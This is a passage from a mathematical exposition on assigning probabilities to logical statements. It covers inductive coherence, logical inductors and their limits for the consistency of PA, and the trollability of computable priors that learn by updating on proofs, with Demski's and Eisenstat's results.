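According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, passing the test does not conflict with converging to a chosen coherent assignment. The test concerns only decidable statements, and the algorithm already handles those correctly, so only the undecidable ones still need to be made to converge to the chosen assignment. No program can tell which statements are decidable, however, so we can't simply use the Benford algorithm for those and Demski's for the rest.

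A program can therefore approximate a coherent assignment and still fail the test, because convergence does not constrain its timely beliefs. A program can also pass the test without ever settling on a probability for the consistency of ZFC.

### Inductive coherence

Inductive coherence addresses the logical relations between claims by extending the laws of probability from rows to diagonals. A sequence of statements is quickly computable if a program prints them in order and reaches the nth by a time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The statements' proofs can be arbitrarily long. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues call a program M with guesses Mₙ(φ) inductively coherent over PA if it meets three conditions for all quickly computable sequences.

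1. Contradiction: Mₙ(0 = 1) converges to 0.
2. Implication: if PA proves for every n that φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. Partition: if PA proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) converges to 1.

For the program f, the partition condition requires the day-n probabilities of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) is neither 0 nor 1" to add to nearly 100% for large n, even if f(n) takes far longer than n days to compute. So a reasoner cannot keep giving 100% to both "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" on day n as n grows. It may still do so for f(7) on day 7, because the conditions allow any finite number of mistakes.

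The simple reasoner in the table also fails. If every φₙ is a theorem, exactly one of the three entries in the list φₙ, "0 = 1", "0 = 1" is true. The probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must go to 1, but the table's reasoner has Mₙ(φₙ) = 0 on every day n.

A reasoner cannot meet this requirement by searching for longer proofs on a fixed schedule. Suppose that on day n it checks every proof of fewer than g(n) symbols, for some computable g. Let σₙ be the statement "this statement has no proof in PA with fewer than g(n) symbols". If σₙ had such a proof, it would be false, and PA could refute it by a finite calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, σₙ is true. PA can prove σₙ by checking all the proofs of fewer than g(n) symbols, but because σₙ is true, the proof must have at least g(n) symbols. The search therefore misses σₙ on day n for every n,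 while an inductively coherent program becomes confident of it in time.

Two statements that PA proves equivalent also get nearly the same timely probability. If φₙ and ψₙ are equivalent, each forms a partition with "not φₙ" and "0 = 1". The probabilities in each partition have a sum that converges to 1, so the difference between the two sums, Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ), converges to 0.

A less obvious consequence of the implication condition is that Mₙ(φₙ) must go to 0 if no two statements in the sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … can both be true, as with "f(7) = 1", "f(7) = 2" and so on. To prove this, let ψₙ be the statement that at least one of φ₁ to φₙ is true. Each ψₙ implies the next, so Mₙ(ψₙ) converges to some p, and Mₙ(not ψₙ) converges to 1 − p. Exactly one of ψₙ₋₁, φₙ and "not ψₙ" is true, so their probabilities on day n add to nearly 1. If Mₙ(ψₙ₋₁) also converges to p, then Mₙ(φₙ) must go to 0. The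 published proof assumes that Mₙ(ψₙ₋₁) converges to p without proving it, but we can check this by applying the implication condition to the sequence ψ₁, ψ₁, ψ₃, ψ₃, ψ₅, ψ₅, …. The entry is ψₙ on odd days and ψₙ₋₁ on even days, so the probabilities of both must approach the same value.

The restriction to quickly computable sequences still lets us cover statements that take a long time to generate. If a program is slow to print each statement, we can make the sequence quickly computable by repeating the latest statement every day until the next is ready. The reasoner then has until the day a statement appears to form a good opinion of it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* builds this delay into an early version of the definition, so that the reasoner has more time to recognise patterns that take longer to express.

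### From the diagonal back to the rows

Inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit because a sequence may consist of one statement φ repeated forever. A program can print that sequence quickly, and its diagonal is the row for φ. Overwriting the diagonal left every limit unchanged only because the statements in the list were all different.

Since φ implies itself, the implication condition makes Mₙ(φ) converge to some P(φ), so P is approximable. If φ is a theorem, the argument for sequences of theorems gives P(φ) = 1. If φ and ψ exclude each other, then "φ", "ψ" and "neither" form a partition, and so do "φ or ψ", "neither" and "0 = 1". Comparing the sums of P over the two partitions gives P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ), so P is coherent.

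A program can approximate a coherent assignment without being inductively coherent. For example, we can take an inductively coherent program and a sequence of different theorems, and replace the program's guess for the nth theorem at step n with 0. Each theorem's guess changes at only one step, so the program still approximates the same coherent assignment, but it is no longer inductively coherent.

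The approximation to Demski's distribution that draws random programs meets all three conditions, a result that *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits mainly to Benja Fallenstein. A long running time doesn't disqualify it, because the definition limits a guess's position in the sequence, not the time needed to compute it. Even an early guess can therefore arrive after a direct calculation would have finished.

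Inductive coherence also does not require probabilities to match frequencies. The partition condition extends to any fixed number of alternatives, because we can treat two of them as one and then split them again. So on day n, the probabilities for the ten possible values of the 10ⁿth digit of π must add to nearly 1. A program can meet this condition by giving 7 a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to give each digit a probability of 1/10, or to learn that a certain computation returns an error one time in ten.

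In April 2016, MIRI reported methods that achieved each property separately. The method for frequencies was a more general successor to the Benford algorithm that learns from the results of small computations to predict large ones, even when there is no limit on how long the results take to arrive. Neither method seemed to help with the other's problem, and MIRI left open whether one algorithm could have both properties. Logical induction, published that September, has both. It also gives each possible value of a far digit of π a probability near 1/10 if those digits are hard to predict.

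## What limiting probabilities say about undecidable statements

A probability of 0.1 for a distant digit of π is easy to interpret, because an agent can compare its probabilities with the results over many digits. Suppose instead that an agent's probabilities for an undecidable statement converge to 0.4. No one will ever prove or refute the statement, so a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true will never pay out, and no one can count how often such statements turn out to be true.

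If a program q stops, PA proves that it does, so every coherent assignment over PA gives "q stops" probability 1. A limiting probability of 0.4 therefore implies that q never stops. Anyone who knew the limit could infer that "q stops" is false, even though the limiting belief is 0.4. No program can infer this from the limit, because it only ever has the guesses.

### What a limit of 0.4 could mean

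Gaifman's theorem gives the most exact answer, which is that 0.4 is the total weight of the completions of PA that contain the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting beliefs of logical induction are coherent, so the theorem applies to them too. This interpretation doesn't require the statement ever to be settled, and it explains how the probability behaves when the agent accepts a new axiom. But it leaves open what the agent is unsure about, since no random process picks a completion of PA. Yuan's answer is that the agent is unsure which model of PA is the true natural numbers. This is an odd thing to doubt, because some models have extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and someone who understands "and so on" does not regard those models as candidates.

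We could instead take 0.4 as a degree of belief that the statement is true of the ordinary natural numbers. People usually want to know whether the twin prime conjecture is true in this sense, and the belief can then be right or wrong. But we can't build this interpretation into the assignment by admitting only models with the ordinary numbers, because every truth of arithmetic would then have probability 1, as Mercier and colleagues show. An agent that is uncertain about arithmetic must therefore give some probability to completions that are false of the ordinary numbers.

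The resulting beliefs fit those numbers badly. An agent that gives probability 0.95 to C₁, the consistency of PA, gives 0.05 to the claim that some proof in PA derives 0 = 1, yet it gives probability 0 to each possible proof doing so.

The limits of an approximable assignment also cannot separate truths from falsehoods. For any cut-off t between 0 and 1, there is a statement ψ that is true exactly when the program's guess about ψ falls below t infinitely often. The limit of these guesses is at most t if ψ is true and at least t if ψ is false. With t = 1/2, the limit either favors the wrong answer about ψ or is exactly 1/2.

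A third interpretation treats 0.4 as a price that only has to fit the other prices. In logical induction, the agent buys and sells tickets on statements at prices equal to its probabilities. The logical induction criterion is that these prices must not let any trader, meaning a trading program that runs in polynomial time, have unlimited possible gains while its possible losses stay bounded. We calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's tickets in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A program whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

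Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two statements φ and ψ that PA cannot prove, although it proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for five dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least ten dollars together. The trader has gained at least five dollars, though none of the tickets will ever pay out. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so in the limit the two prices must add to at least a dollar.

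This explains how a program can arrive at a probability without observing an outcome. But such trades constrain only the relations between prices. If the price of φ is 0.4, the price of its negation must be 0.6, but prices of 0.7 and 0.3 would be equally consistent. The price interpretation is compatible with the one in terms of completions, and logical induction supports both. It gives much less support to the interpretation in terms of truth, which most people would prefer.

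### Limits that stay away from 0 and 1

A logical inductor's limiting probability for an undecidable statement φ is never 0 or 1, a property called non-dogmatism. Suppose that the price of φ fell towards 0. A trader could buy one ticket when the price is below 1/2, another when it is below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, for less than a dollar in total. Since PA never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and every ticket is worth a dollar. The trader's possible gains would be unlimited, which the criterion forbids. The price of φ cannot approach 1 either, by the same argument applied to "not φ".

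The trader never collects any of this money. Its gains count only because the criterion covers every world that the theorems do not rule out. If we valued tickets by what is true of the ordinary numbers, a trader who bought tickets on "PA is inconsistent" would lose the dollar. Non-dogmatism therefore depends partly on how the criterion defines a gain.

It also applies only to the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether they meet the criterion.

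Simple statements stay further from 0 and 1. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print φ. There is a positive constant C, the same for all statements, such that if the theory does not refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2⁻ᵏ,

and if the theory does not prove φ, P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2⁻ᵏ.

The proof of the lower bound uses a family of traders. For each number m, one trader buys up to m + 1 tickets on any statement priced below 2⁻ᵏ/(m + 1), estimating 2⁻ᵏ from the shortest suitable input found so far. It spends at most 2⁻ᵏ dollars on each statement and at most one dollar in total. If no constant C worked, every trader in the family could buy m + 1 tickets on some statement that the theory does not refute, for a possible net gain of at least m. A single trader could then divide its money among the strategies in the family and have unlimited possible gains with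 bounded risk.

The theorem gives no value for C, which makes the bound less informative. For a statement with k = 20, the limiting probability is at least C/1,048,576, but we can't tell from this whether it is nearer to 0.4 or to 0.0004.

A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a stronger guarantee. ZFC, for example, uses a membership symbol whose meaning pure logic does not fix. If an agent gave each of infinitely many independent axioms a probability of 1/2, the probability that they all hold would be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this does not happen to a logical inductor. If a program can list statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are jointly consistent with the theory, there is a positive ε such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. Letting φₙ be the first n axioms of ZFC joined by "and" shows that ZFC as a whole has positive probability, provided it is consistent. In the proof, each trader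 buys at most m + 1 tickets across the whole sequence, always for less than 1/(m + 1) each, and every ticket is worth a dollar in a world where all the axioms hold.

These guarantees matter when an agent adopts a new axiom. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on statements the theory has not settled, while conditioning dogmatic beliefs can cause problems. A conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities, and early probabilities may be so incoherent that the ratio exceeds 1. For example, if the probabilities on day 17 are 0.12 for "φ and ψ" and 0.01 for ψ, the ratio is 12. The definition therefore caps the conditional probability at 1.

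The conditional probabilities can be nonsensical early on, but they still form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ as an extra axiom. We can also add a sequence of axioms, one each day, if a program can print them quickly. An inductor that starts with no axioms thus becomes an inductor over PA when we condition it on PA's axioms. *what are universal inductors again* describes a version in which we can use one inductor over bit strings for PA, ZFC or second-order arithmetic. Each bit represents a statement, and we condition on the bits for proven theorems.

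With Demski's distribution, adding an axiom to the theory gave different probabilities from conditioning on it. Logical induction does not guarantee that the two agree either. The theorem guarantees only that conditioning produces a logical inductor over the larger theory, and different inductors over that theory can assign different probabilities.

### Why the limit outdoes the universal semimeasure

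We can also use limiting probabilities to predict sequences of bits. We add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each true or false, that do not appear in the theory's axioms. The string 011 corresponds to the statement "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃", and P∞(011) is its limiting probability. Let M be the universal semimeasure, the function used in Solomonoff induction. Garrabrant and colleagues show that P∞ dominates M, which means that for some positive constant c, P∞(σ) ≥ c · M(σ) for every finite string σ. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying shares in strings whose probabilities are too low compared with M.

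The domination is strict, because M does not dominate P∞. The proof uses a set of infinite strings that has positive probability under P∞ and zero probability under M.

We number all programs and call an infinite string of bits separating if its nth bit is 1 whenever program n stops and outputs 1, and 0 whenever program n stops and outputs 0. The other bits can be either. We can list these requirements by running all programs in parallel and adding a requirement each time a program stops with output 0 or 1. The requirements never conflict, so by the theorem about listable axioms, there is a positive limiting probability ε that they all hold together.

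No program can compute a separating string, because another program could look up the bit for its own number and output the opposite. No program can compute a completion of PA for the same reason.

Suppose now that M gave the separating strings a total weight r greater than 0. We could then compute one of them as follows.

1. Consider the initial segments of a given length that some separating string has. As the length grows, their total weight under M falls towards r, so at some length it is at most 6r/5. There are finitely many of these segments, and we write them into a program.
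2. To find bit n, the program considers longer and longer strings that begin with one of the segments. It raises its lower bounds on their weights until it has found a total of at least q, a fixed rational number between 4r/5 and r.
3. The program outputs whichever value of bit n has at least half of the weight it has found.

If the output were wrong, strings with a total weight of at least 2r/5 would have the wrong nth bit. That would leave at most 6r/5 − 2r/5 = 4r/5 for the separating strings, but their weight is r. So the program is always right and computes a separating string, which is impossible. M must therefore give the separating strings weight 0. This means M does not dominate P∞, because if it did, it would give these strings at least a fixed positive fraction of ε.

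This is compatible with M being universal, because P∞ is approximable only in the limit, not from below.

The result applies to completions of PA because any completion contains the correct output of every program that stops, so we can compute a separating string from it. M therefore gives weight 0 to the set of all completions of PA, while P∞ gives it positive weight. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to explain why we can't get good beliefs about arithmetic by conditioning M on more of PA's axioms each day. The probability of the axioms used so far would go to 0, and the conditional probabilities might not be well behaved.

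### The consistency of PA and programs that never stop

For any number m, let Con(m) be the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with m or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, PA proves every Con(m), but checking every candidate proof may take far too long, for instance when m is an exponential tower of a million 10s.

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. A program can write down the statement Con(f(n)) quickly because it only needs the definition of f and the number n, not the value of f(n). Logical inductors learn to give high probability to quickly computable sequences of theorems by the day each one appears. The probability they give Con(f(n)) on day n therefore converges to 1, long before anyone could check the proofs.

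The same holds for theories stronger than PA. If ZFC is consistent, the day-n probability that an inductor over PA assigns to ZFC having no contradiction within f(n) symbols also converges to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that neither result is impressive alone. A program could get both by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until then. By contrast, given a quickly computable sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's day-n probability that the nth theory is inconsistent converges to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

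In the limit, each Con(m) has probability 1, but C₁, the statement that Con(m) holds for every m, has probability strictly below 1. If PA is consistent, it does not refute "PA is inconsistent", so by non-dogmatism that statement has a positive limiting probability. This probability belongs to completions of PA in which the proof of 0 = 1 has a length greater than every ordinary number. No theorem of PA excludes these completions, so further deduction never eliminates their probability. The theorems about logical induction do not guarantee that the limit for C₁ is high.

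If we accept C₁ as an axiom by conditioning on it, we get an inductor over PA with C₁. This larger theory cannot prove its own consistency, C₂, and the limiting probability of C₂ is below 1 for the same reason. If we add C₂, the limiting probability of C₃ is also below 1.

The consistency statement C₁ means that a program searching for a contradiction in PA never stops. More generally, if PA proves only true statements about which programs stop, the limiting probability of "q stops" depends on the program q as follows.

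| What q does | Limiting probability of "q stops" |
|---|---|
| Stops | 1 |
| Never stops, and PA proves this | 0 |
| Never stops, but PA cannot prove this | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

In the last case, for every computable f, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to q stopping within f(n) steps still converges to 0. The probability that remains on "q stops" belongs to completions in which q stops after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number.

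Logical inductors do better with programs that stop. If a program quickly prints a sequence of programs that all stop, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth one stopping converges to 1, however long each runs. On any particular day, though, the inductor may be unable to distinguish a program that runs for an enormous time from one that never stops. It assigns a low probability to either one finishing early.

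### Whether the doubt about consistency is a defect

A mathematician may well find this uncertainty unreasonable. The axioms of PA are plainly true of the natural numbers, and true statements cannot contradict each other, so PA is consistent. In the limit, the inductor assigns probability 1 to every axiom and everything that follows from them, but a lower probability to their consistency. It seems to have missed a simple inference.

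The mathematician is right about C₁, and we can give the inductor this conclusion by adding C₁ as an axiom or by running the inductor over ZFC, which proves C₁. But over ZFC, its limiting probability for the consistency of ZFC is below 1, and a set theorist could make the same complaint. The argument from the truth of the axioms always uses something that the theory cannot prove.

A general fix would have to give probability 1 to every true Π1 statement, and the earlier proof shows that no coherent approximable assignment over PA can do this. A reply on the forum page *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* explains that logical induction cannot distinguish the ordinary numbers from a nonstandard model. Its further claim that no alternative could do better is too strong, because the earlier ratings that start at 1 and drop to 0 only after a refutation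 do reach certainty about C₁, though they are incoherent. Dropping approximability would also work. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that approximable methods that keep a little coherence go wrong about some true Π2 statements instead.

Garrabrant and colleagues defend the doubt because it keeps conditioning safe for every consistent axiom, including "PA is inconsistent", which few people will ever want to add. No program can decide in general which unproved statements are safe to rule out, so an inductor does better to rule out none. This is a good reason to design an inductor with a limit below 1 for C₁, but it is not evidence that PA might be inconsistent. The doubt is a defect only if we take the limit as a considered opinion about the ordinary numbers.

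### How far the values depend on arbitrary choices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct their inductor by listing all polynomial-time traders and combining them into one. The kth trader, with a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Each day the algorithm goes through a list of possible sets of prices and picks the first at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. The theory doesn't determine the order of either list. A trader that keeps buying tickets on C₁ has more influence on their price if it comes early in the list of traders.

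Closure under conditioning shows how much freedom the criterion leaves. Suppose a logical inductor over PA with the extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … has a limiting probability of 0.95 for C₁. The first twenty symbols have 2²⁰ possible patterns. The limiting probabilities of these patterns add to 1, so at least one pattern, B, has a limiting probability of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

If we condition the inductor on "C₁ is false, or B holds", the new limiting probability of C₁ is the original limiting probability of "C₁ is true, and B holds" divided by that of "C₁ is false, or B holds". The numerator is at most 2⁻²⁰ and the denominator is at least 0.05, so the new probability is at most about 0.00002. If we condition on "C₁ is true, or B holds" instead, the new probability is above 0.99999.

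Both conditional markets are still logical inductors over PA if we look only at their prices for arithmetical statements. The added axiom does not restrict arithmetic, because we can satisfy it by letting the new symbols follow pattern B, whatever we assume about C₁. A trader who deals only in arithmetical statements therefore faces the same plausible worlds as before and has no new way to profit.

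One logical inductor over PA can assign the consistency of PA a limiting probability close to 1, while another assigns it one close to 0. Both have the same limiting probabilities for every statement that PA can prove or refute, and for every computable f, both assign Con(f(n)) probabilities that approach 1 as n grows. We can construct such a pair of inductors for any undecidable statement in the same way. A limiting probability of 0.4 therefore depends on the particular inductor, and we can't treat it as a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the statement.

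We can't remove the dependence by averaging all the possible limits, either. According to a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, there are only countably many logical inductors, and so only countably many limits, but any two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, so most of these averages are not the limit of any inductor.

The choice of polynomial time for the traders is less important. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, keeping only a sparse sequence of a polynomial-time inductor's days gives an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. Skipping days does not change the limit. Conversely, an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders also withstands polynomial-time traders, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader. The two classes of trader therefore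 allow exactly the same limits.

A weaker kind of objectivity may still be possible. Any two universal semimeasures dominate each other, so their values for a string differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. *universal inductors* leaves open whether the same is true of the limits of universal inductors, a variant of logical inductors that starts with no axioms and is coherent at every stage. If so, two inductors could still assign 0.4 and 0.0004 to the same statement, but the constant factor would limit how much they could disagree about long sequences of evidence.

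Some comparisons between limiting probabilities are the same for every logical inductor over PA. By coherence alone, C₂ is at most as probable as C₁. If C₂ is true, non-dogmatism also gives "C₁ but not C₂" a positive probability, so C₂ is strictly less probable. The probabilities of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on therefore decrease in every inductor for as long as the statements are true, although inductors may disagree about every value.

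## Computable priors that learn logic by updating on proofs

The agent in this section starts with a prior that a program can compute to any accuracy and that obeys only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It then conditions on each theorem it learns, as a Bayesian would condition on an observation, so it always has definite probabilities and a rule for changing them. A logical inductor instead changes its probabilities by running its market for another day, and Demski's program recalculates its whole distribution when it finds a contradiction. The hope is that the agent's probabilities will become coherent over PA as it learns more theorems.

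Propositional logic treats a statement such as "for every x, F(x)" as an atom, a unit with no visible parts. A program can check whether statements contradict each other at this level with a truth table, which lists every way of making the atoms true or false. The simplest suitable prior decides whether each atom is true by a separate toss of a fair coin. The proof that no coherent assignment over PA is computable does not apply to this prior, because the prior can give a theorem of PA a probability of 1/2.

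### Coherence relative to what a person has worked out

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) begins with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking's response to the bookmaker argument. The argument relies on bets that lose money in every possible world, so its conclusion depends on which worlds count as possible. If only logically possible worlds count, the agent must be certain of every logical truth. Hacking instead counts every world that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning.

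As a person works out how statements are logically related, her probabilities must satisfy more of the laws of probability. Suppose she assigns probabilities to three statements A, B and C, and has not noticed that C means "A or B". She considers eight worlds possible, and no choice of probabilities exposes her to a sure loss, even if she thinks C less likely than A. Once she notices what C means, four worlds remain, and P(C) must be at least as large as both P(A) and P(B), and no larger than P(A) + P(B). If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

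Sinan Dogramaci objects that such a norm is empty, since any logical truth might be one that somebody has not yet seen. Pettigrew replies that it still requires each person to respect what they have established. A logic teacher who has derived a formula many times and still gives it a probability of 0.5 violates the norm. This answers the objection, but the norm requires very little of someone who never reasons. Pettigrew uses a theorem of Good's about the value of information to explain when such ignorance deserves criticism. He keeps omniscience as a requirement for ideal agents with unlimited computing power and storage.

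Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), started from the puzzle of how evidence that is already known can support a theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for over half a century. Evidence that everyone already accepts has probability 1, so conditioning on it cannot raise anyone's confidence in the theory. Garber's answer is that confidence rose because people learned the logical relation between the theory h and the evidence e.

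To represent this, he adds an atom "h ⊢ e", read as "h entails e", for each pair of statements. Truth tables place no constraint on an atom, so the agent can be unsure of it without being incoherent at the propositional level. He adds one rule, (K), which says that the probability of e given both h and "h ⊢ e" is 1. He proves that this rule still allows every entailment claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except claims that a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0.

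In his numerical example, e is certain, h has probability 0.4, "h ⊢ e" has probability 0.4, and the two together have probability 0.3. When the agent learns the entailment, its probability for h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber prefers conditioning to a rule like the one Good suggested, on which the agent only restores coherence after discovering a logical relation. Under that rule, learning that h entails e requires only that P(e given h) become 1, which the agent can achieve by lowering P(h), raising P(h and e), or raising both. The rule therefore doesn't determine whether h becomes more or less probable. If e is already certain, P(e given h) is already 1, and the rule requires no change. Conditioning gives a single answer, but that answer depends on the prior. Garber proves that h becomes more probable on some priors, but doesn't show that a reasonable prior would be one of them.

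### Pushing a belief up and down with true theorems

Under the fair-coin prior, each proof that an atom A implies a new atom halves the odds of A. If the agent learns that A implies k other atoms, the probability of A drops from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), which is 1/3 for one atom and 1/33 for five. If the agent learns instead that each of five atoms implies A, the probability of A rises from 1/2 to 32/33.

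This can be sensible. Demski's example in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this may well lower someone's confidence in the axiom.

But suppose B₁ to B₅ are themselves theorems. Then "A implies B₁" is true for a reason that has nothing to do with A. If the agent went on to learn all five Bs, the probability of A would return to 1/2. Until it does, someone who shows it the implications and withholds the Bs has lowered its belief in A by telling it only truths. Demski calls this trolling, and he proves that every prior of a very general kind is open to it. The prior P must meet three conditions:

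1. P is computable.
2. P is coherent with respect to propositional logic.
3. P gives no theorem probability 0.

For any statement A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can then push the probability of A arbitrarily close to 0 with one sequence of theorems, and arbitrarily close to 1 with another.

The main step, which Demski credits primarily to Scott Garrabrant, is to find a theorem B that the agent considers no more than about 50% likely given A. We can build one with a variant of the earlier program R. Let R estimate the probability of "R outputs 1" given A to within 0.01, then output 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. R always stops, so PA proves what it outputs. If it outputs 1, then "R outputs 1" is a theorem whose probability given A is below 0.51. If it outputs 0, "R does not output 1" is a theorem whose probability given A is at most 0.51. (Demski's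 own argument relies on the fact that no program can separate theorems from refutable statements. It gives a factor of exactly 1/2, but requires an exact comparison with 1/2, which estimates of P cannot always provide.)

The troll now shows the agent "A implies B", which is a theorem because B is. Conditioning on it removes the cases in which A is true and B is false, and leaves every case in which A is false. The odds of A therefore fall to at most 0.51 times their previous value. The new distribution is also computable, so the troll can write a new R and repeat the process. To raise the probability of A, it uses "not A" in place of A. If each step changes the odds by a factor of about two, seven steps take A from 50% to below 1%, and fourteen more take it above 99%.

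The swings can go on forever as long as the probability of A never reaches 0 or 1. It never reaches either value if A is undecidable and the prior gives positive probability to every statement that is not a propositional contradiction, as the fair-coin prior does. The troll can also fit these steps into a sequence that eventually includes every theorem, so updating on proofs of all theorems does not guarantee convergence. If A is decidable, the manipulation works until a proof or refutation of A appears.

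Running the agent's prior inside R may take a lot of computing power, but Demski points out in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that the argument does not depend on halving the odds each time. Theorems that each cut the odds by 1% would halve them after 69 steps.

Conditioning on "B is provable" instead of B still allows trolling, though for a somewhat narrower range of statements, as Demski's first theorem shows. He had hoped for updates of this kind, which an agent's earlier self would endorse, in a logic where everything provable is true. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he reconsidered the assumptions behind them. He worried less about malicious outsiders than about agents misleading themselves, since an agent's own search could find proofs in an unfortunate order.

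Demski passes on a remark from a discussion at MIRI about where the proofs come from. Someone who sees coloured balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether another person picked them at random or chose them to make a point. Likewise, an agent that conditions on "A implies B" takes into account that the implication is true, but not that its source chose to mention it.

### Eisenstat's prior

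In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that no one can troll in this way. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the construction as Demski's random drawing of statements, with truth tables in place of the halting oracle. Every statement φ has a positive chance μ(φ) of being drawn, and P(φ) is the probability that φ is among the statements the process keeps.

Eisenstat interpreted the list as the statements that a source announces, in order. When the source's nth announcement is ψ, the agent conditions on "the nth entry is ψ", not just on ψ. Later draws depend on earlier ones only through which statements are already on the list, so this Bayesian update is equivalent to writing down the announcements so far and continuing the process from there. With Demski's distribution, rerunning the process after a proof gave different probabilities from conditioning.

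As long as φ does not contradict what the source has already announced, the source will announce φ next with probability at least μ(φ). So whichever theorems are selected, the agent's probability for φ never falls below μ(φ) until the announcements rule φ out. By the same argument for the negation, it never exceeds 1 − μ(not φ) until they imply φ.

We can compare this with the fair-coin prior on the earlier example. Suppose nearly all the weight is spread evenly over A, B₁ to B₅ and their negations, at about 1/12 each, and we learn from the source that A implies some of the Bs. Let f(j) be the probability of A when j of those Bs are still open. The next draw that matters is A with probability 1/(2j + 2), which makes A true. With probability j/(2j + 2) it is one of the open Bs, which leaves j − 1 open. Otherwise it is "not A" or the negation of an open B, and A is false. So f(j) = (1 + j ·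 f(j − 1))/(2j + 2), starting from f(0) = 1/2.

| Implications announced | P(A), fair-coin prior | P(A), Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |

However many more implications the source announces, A cannot fall below about 1/12, whereas the fair-coin prior has no such floor.

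The floor gives most statements little protection, though, because at most a thousand statements can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. If A is much lighter than the five Bs, the process will almost certainly settle all the Bs before it draws A or "not A". The Bs all come out true with probability 1/32, and A is then true half the time, so the five implications lower A's probability to about 1/64, which is less than under the fair-coin prior. A troll can still move such beliefs a long way, but it can't keep moving them back and forth forever.

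### Why the prior is computable and why it converges

A program can compute P(φ) to within any requested error because φ is unlikely to stay unsettled for long. As long as the list implies neither φ nor its negation, each step settles φ with probability at least μ(φ) + μ(not φ). If both weights are 1/100, the chance that φ is still unsettled after 342 steps is below 1/1,000. The program can therefore go through enough possible lists of that length, check them with truth tables, and add up the probabilities of those that imply φ. The same method works after any number of announcements.

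Now suppose that the announcements continue forever and never settle φ. To show that the agent's probabilities for φ converge, we can choose, for any small ε, a finite set S of statements that contains φ and leaves the statements outside S with a total weight below μ(φ) · ε/2. If we keep drawing, φ comes up before anything outside S with probability more than 1/(1 + ε/2), which is above 1 − ε/2. When this happens, only draws from S affect whether φ gets in.

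The process treats draws from S according to which combinations of truth values for the members of S are still possible. There are finitely many combinations and an announcement can only rule them out, so after some announcement the set of possible combinations stops changing. From then on, the same draws from S lead to the same result, and the agent's probabilities for φ at any two later stages differ by less than ε. (This version of the proof follows a reader's comment on the original post.)

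The limit depends on which statements the source eventually announces but not on their order, because the order does not affect which combinations are left at the end. If the source announces exactly the theorems of PA, the limit is Demski's distribution over PA with the same weights, and so is coherent over PA. This is because the combinations left at the end are exactly those consistent with PA, so with probability near 1 the two processes make the same decisions until φ comes up. The limiting probability that Eisenstat's agent gives to C₁, the consistency of PA, therefore depends on the weights in the same way as before.

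The agent is certain that its source will eventually announce either φ or "not φ" for every φ. This is false if the source announces only theorems of PA, because it will then announce neither when φ is undecidable. Convergence does not depend on this expectation, but the agent never learns that the source will leave some sentences unsettled.

### What the Bayesian update costs

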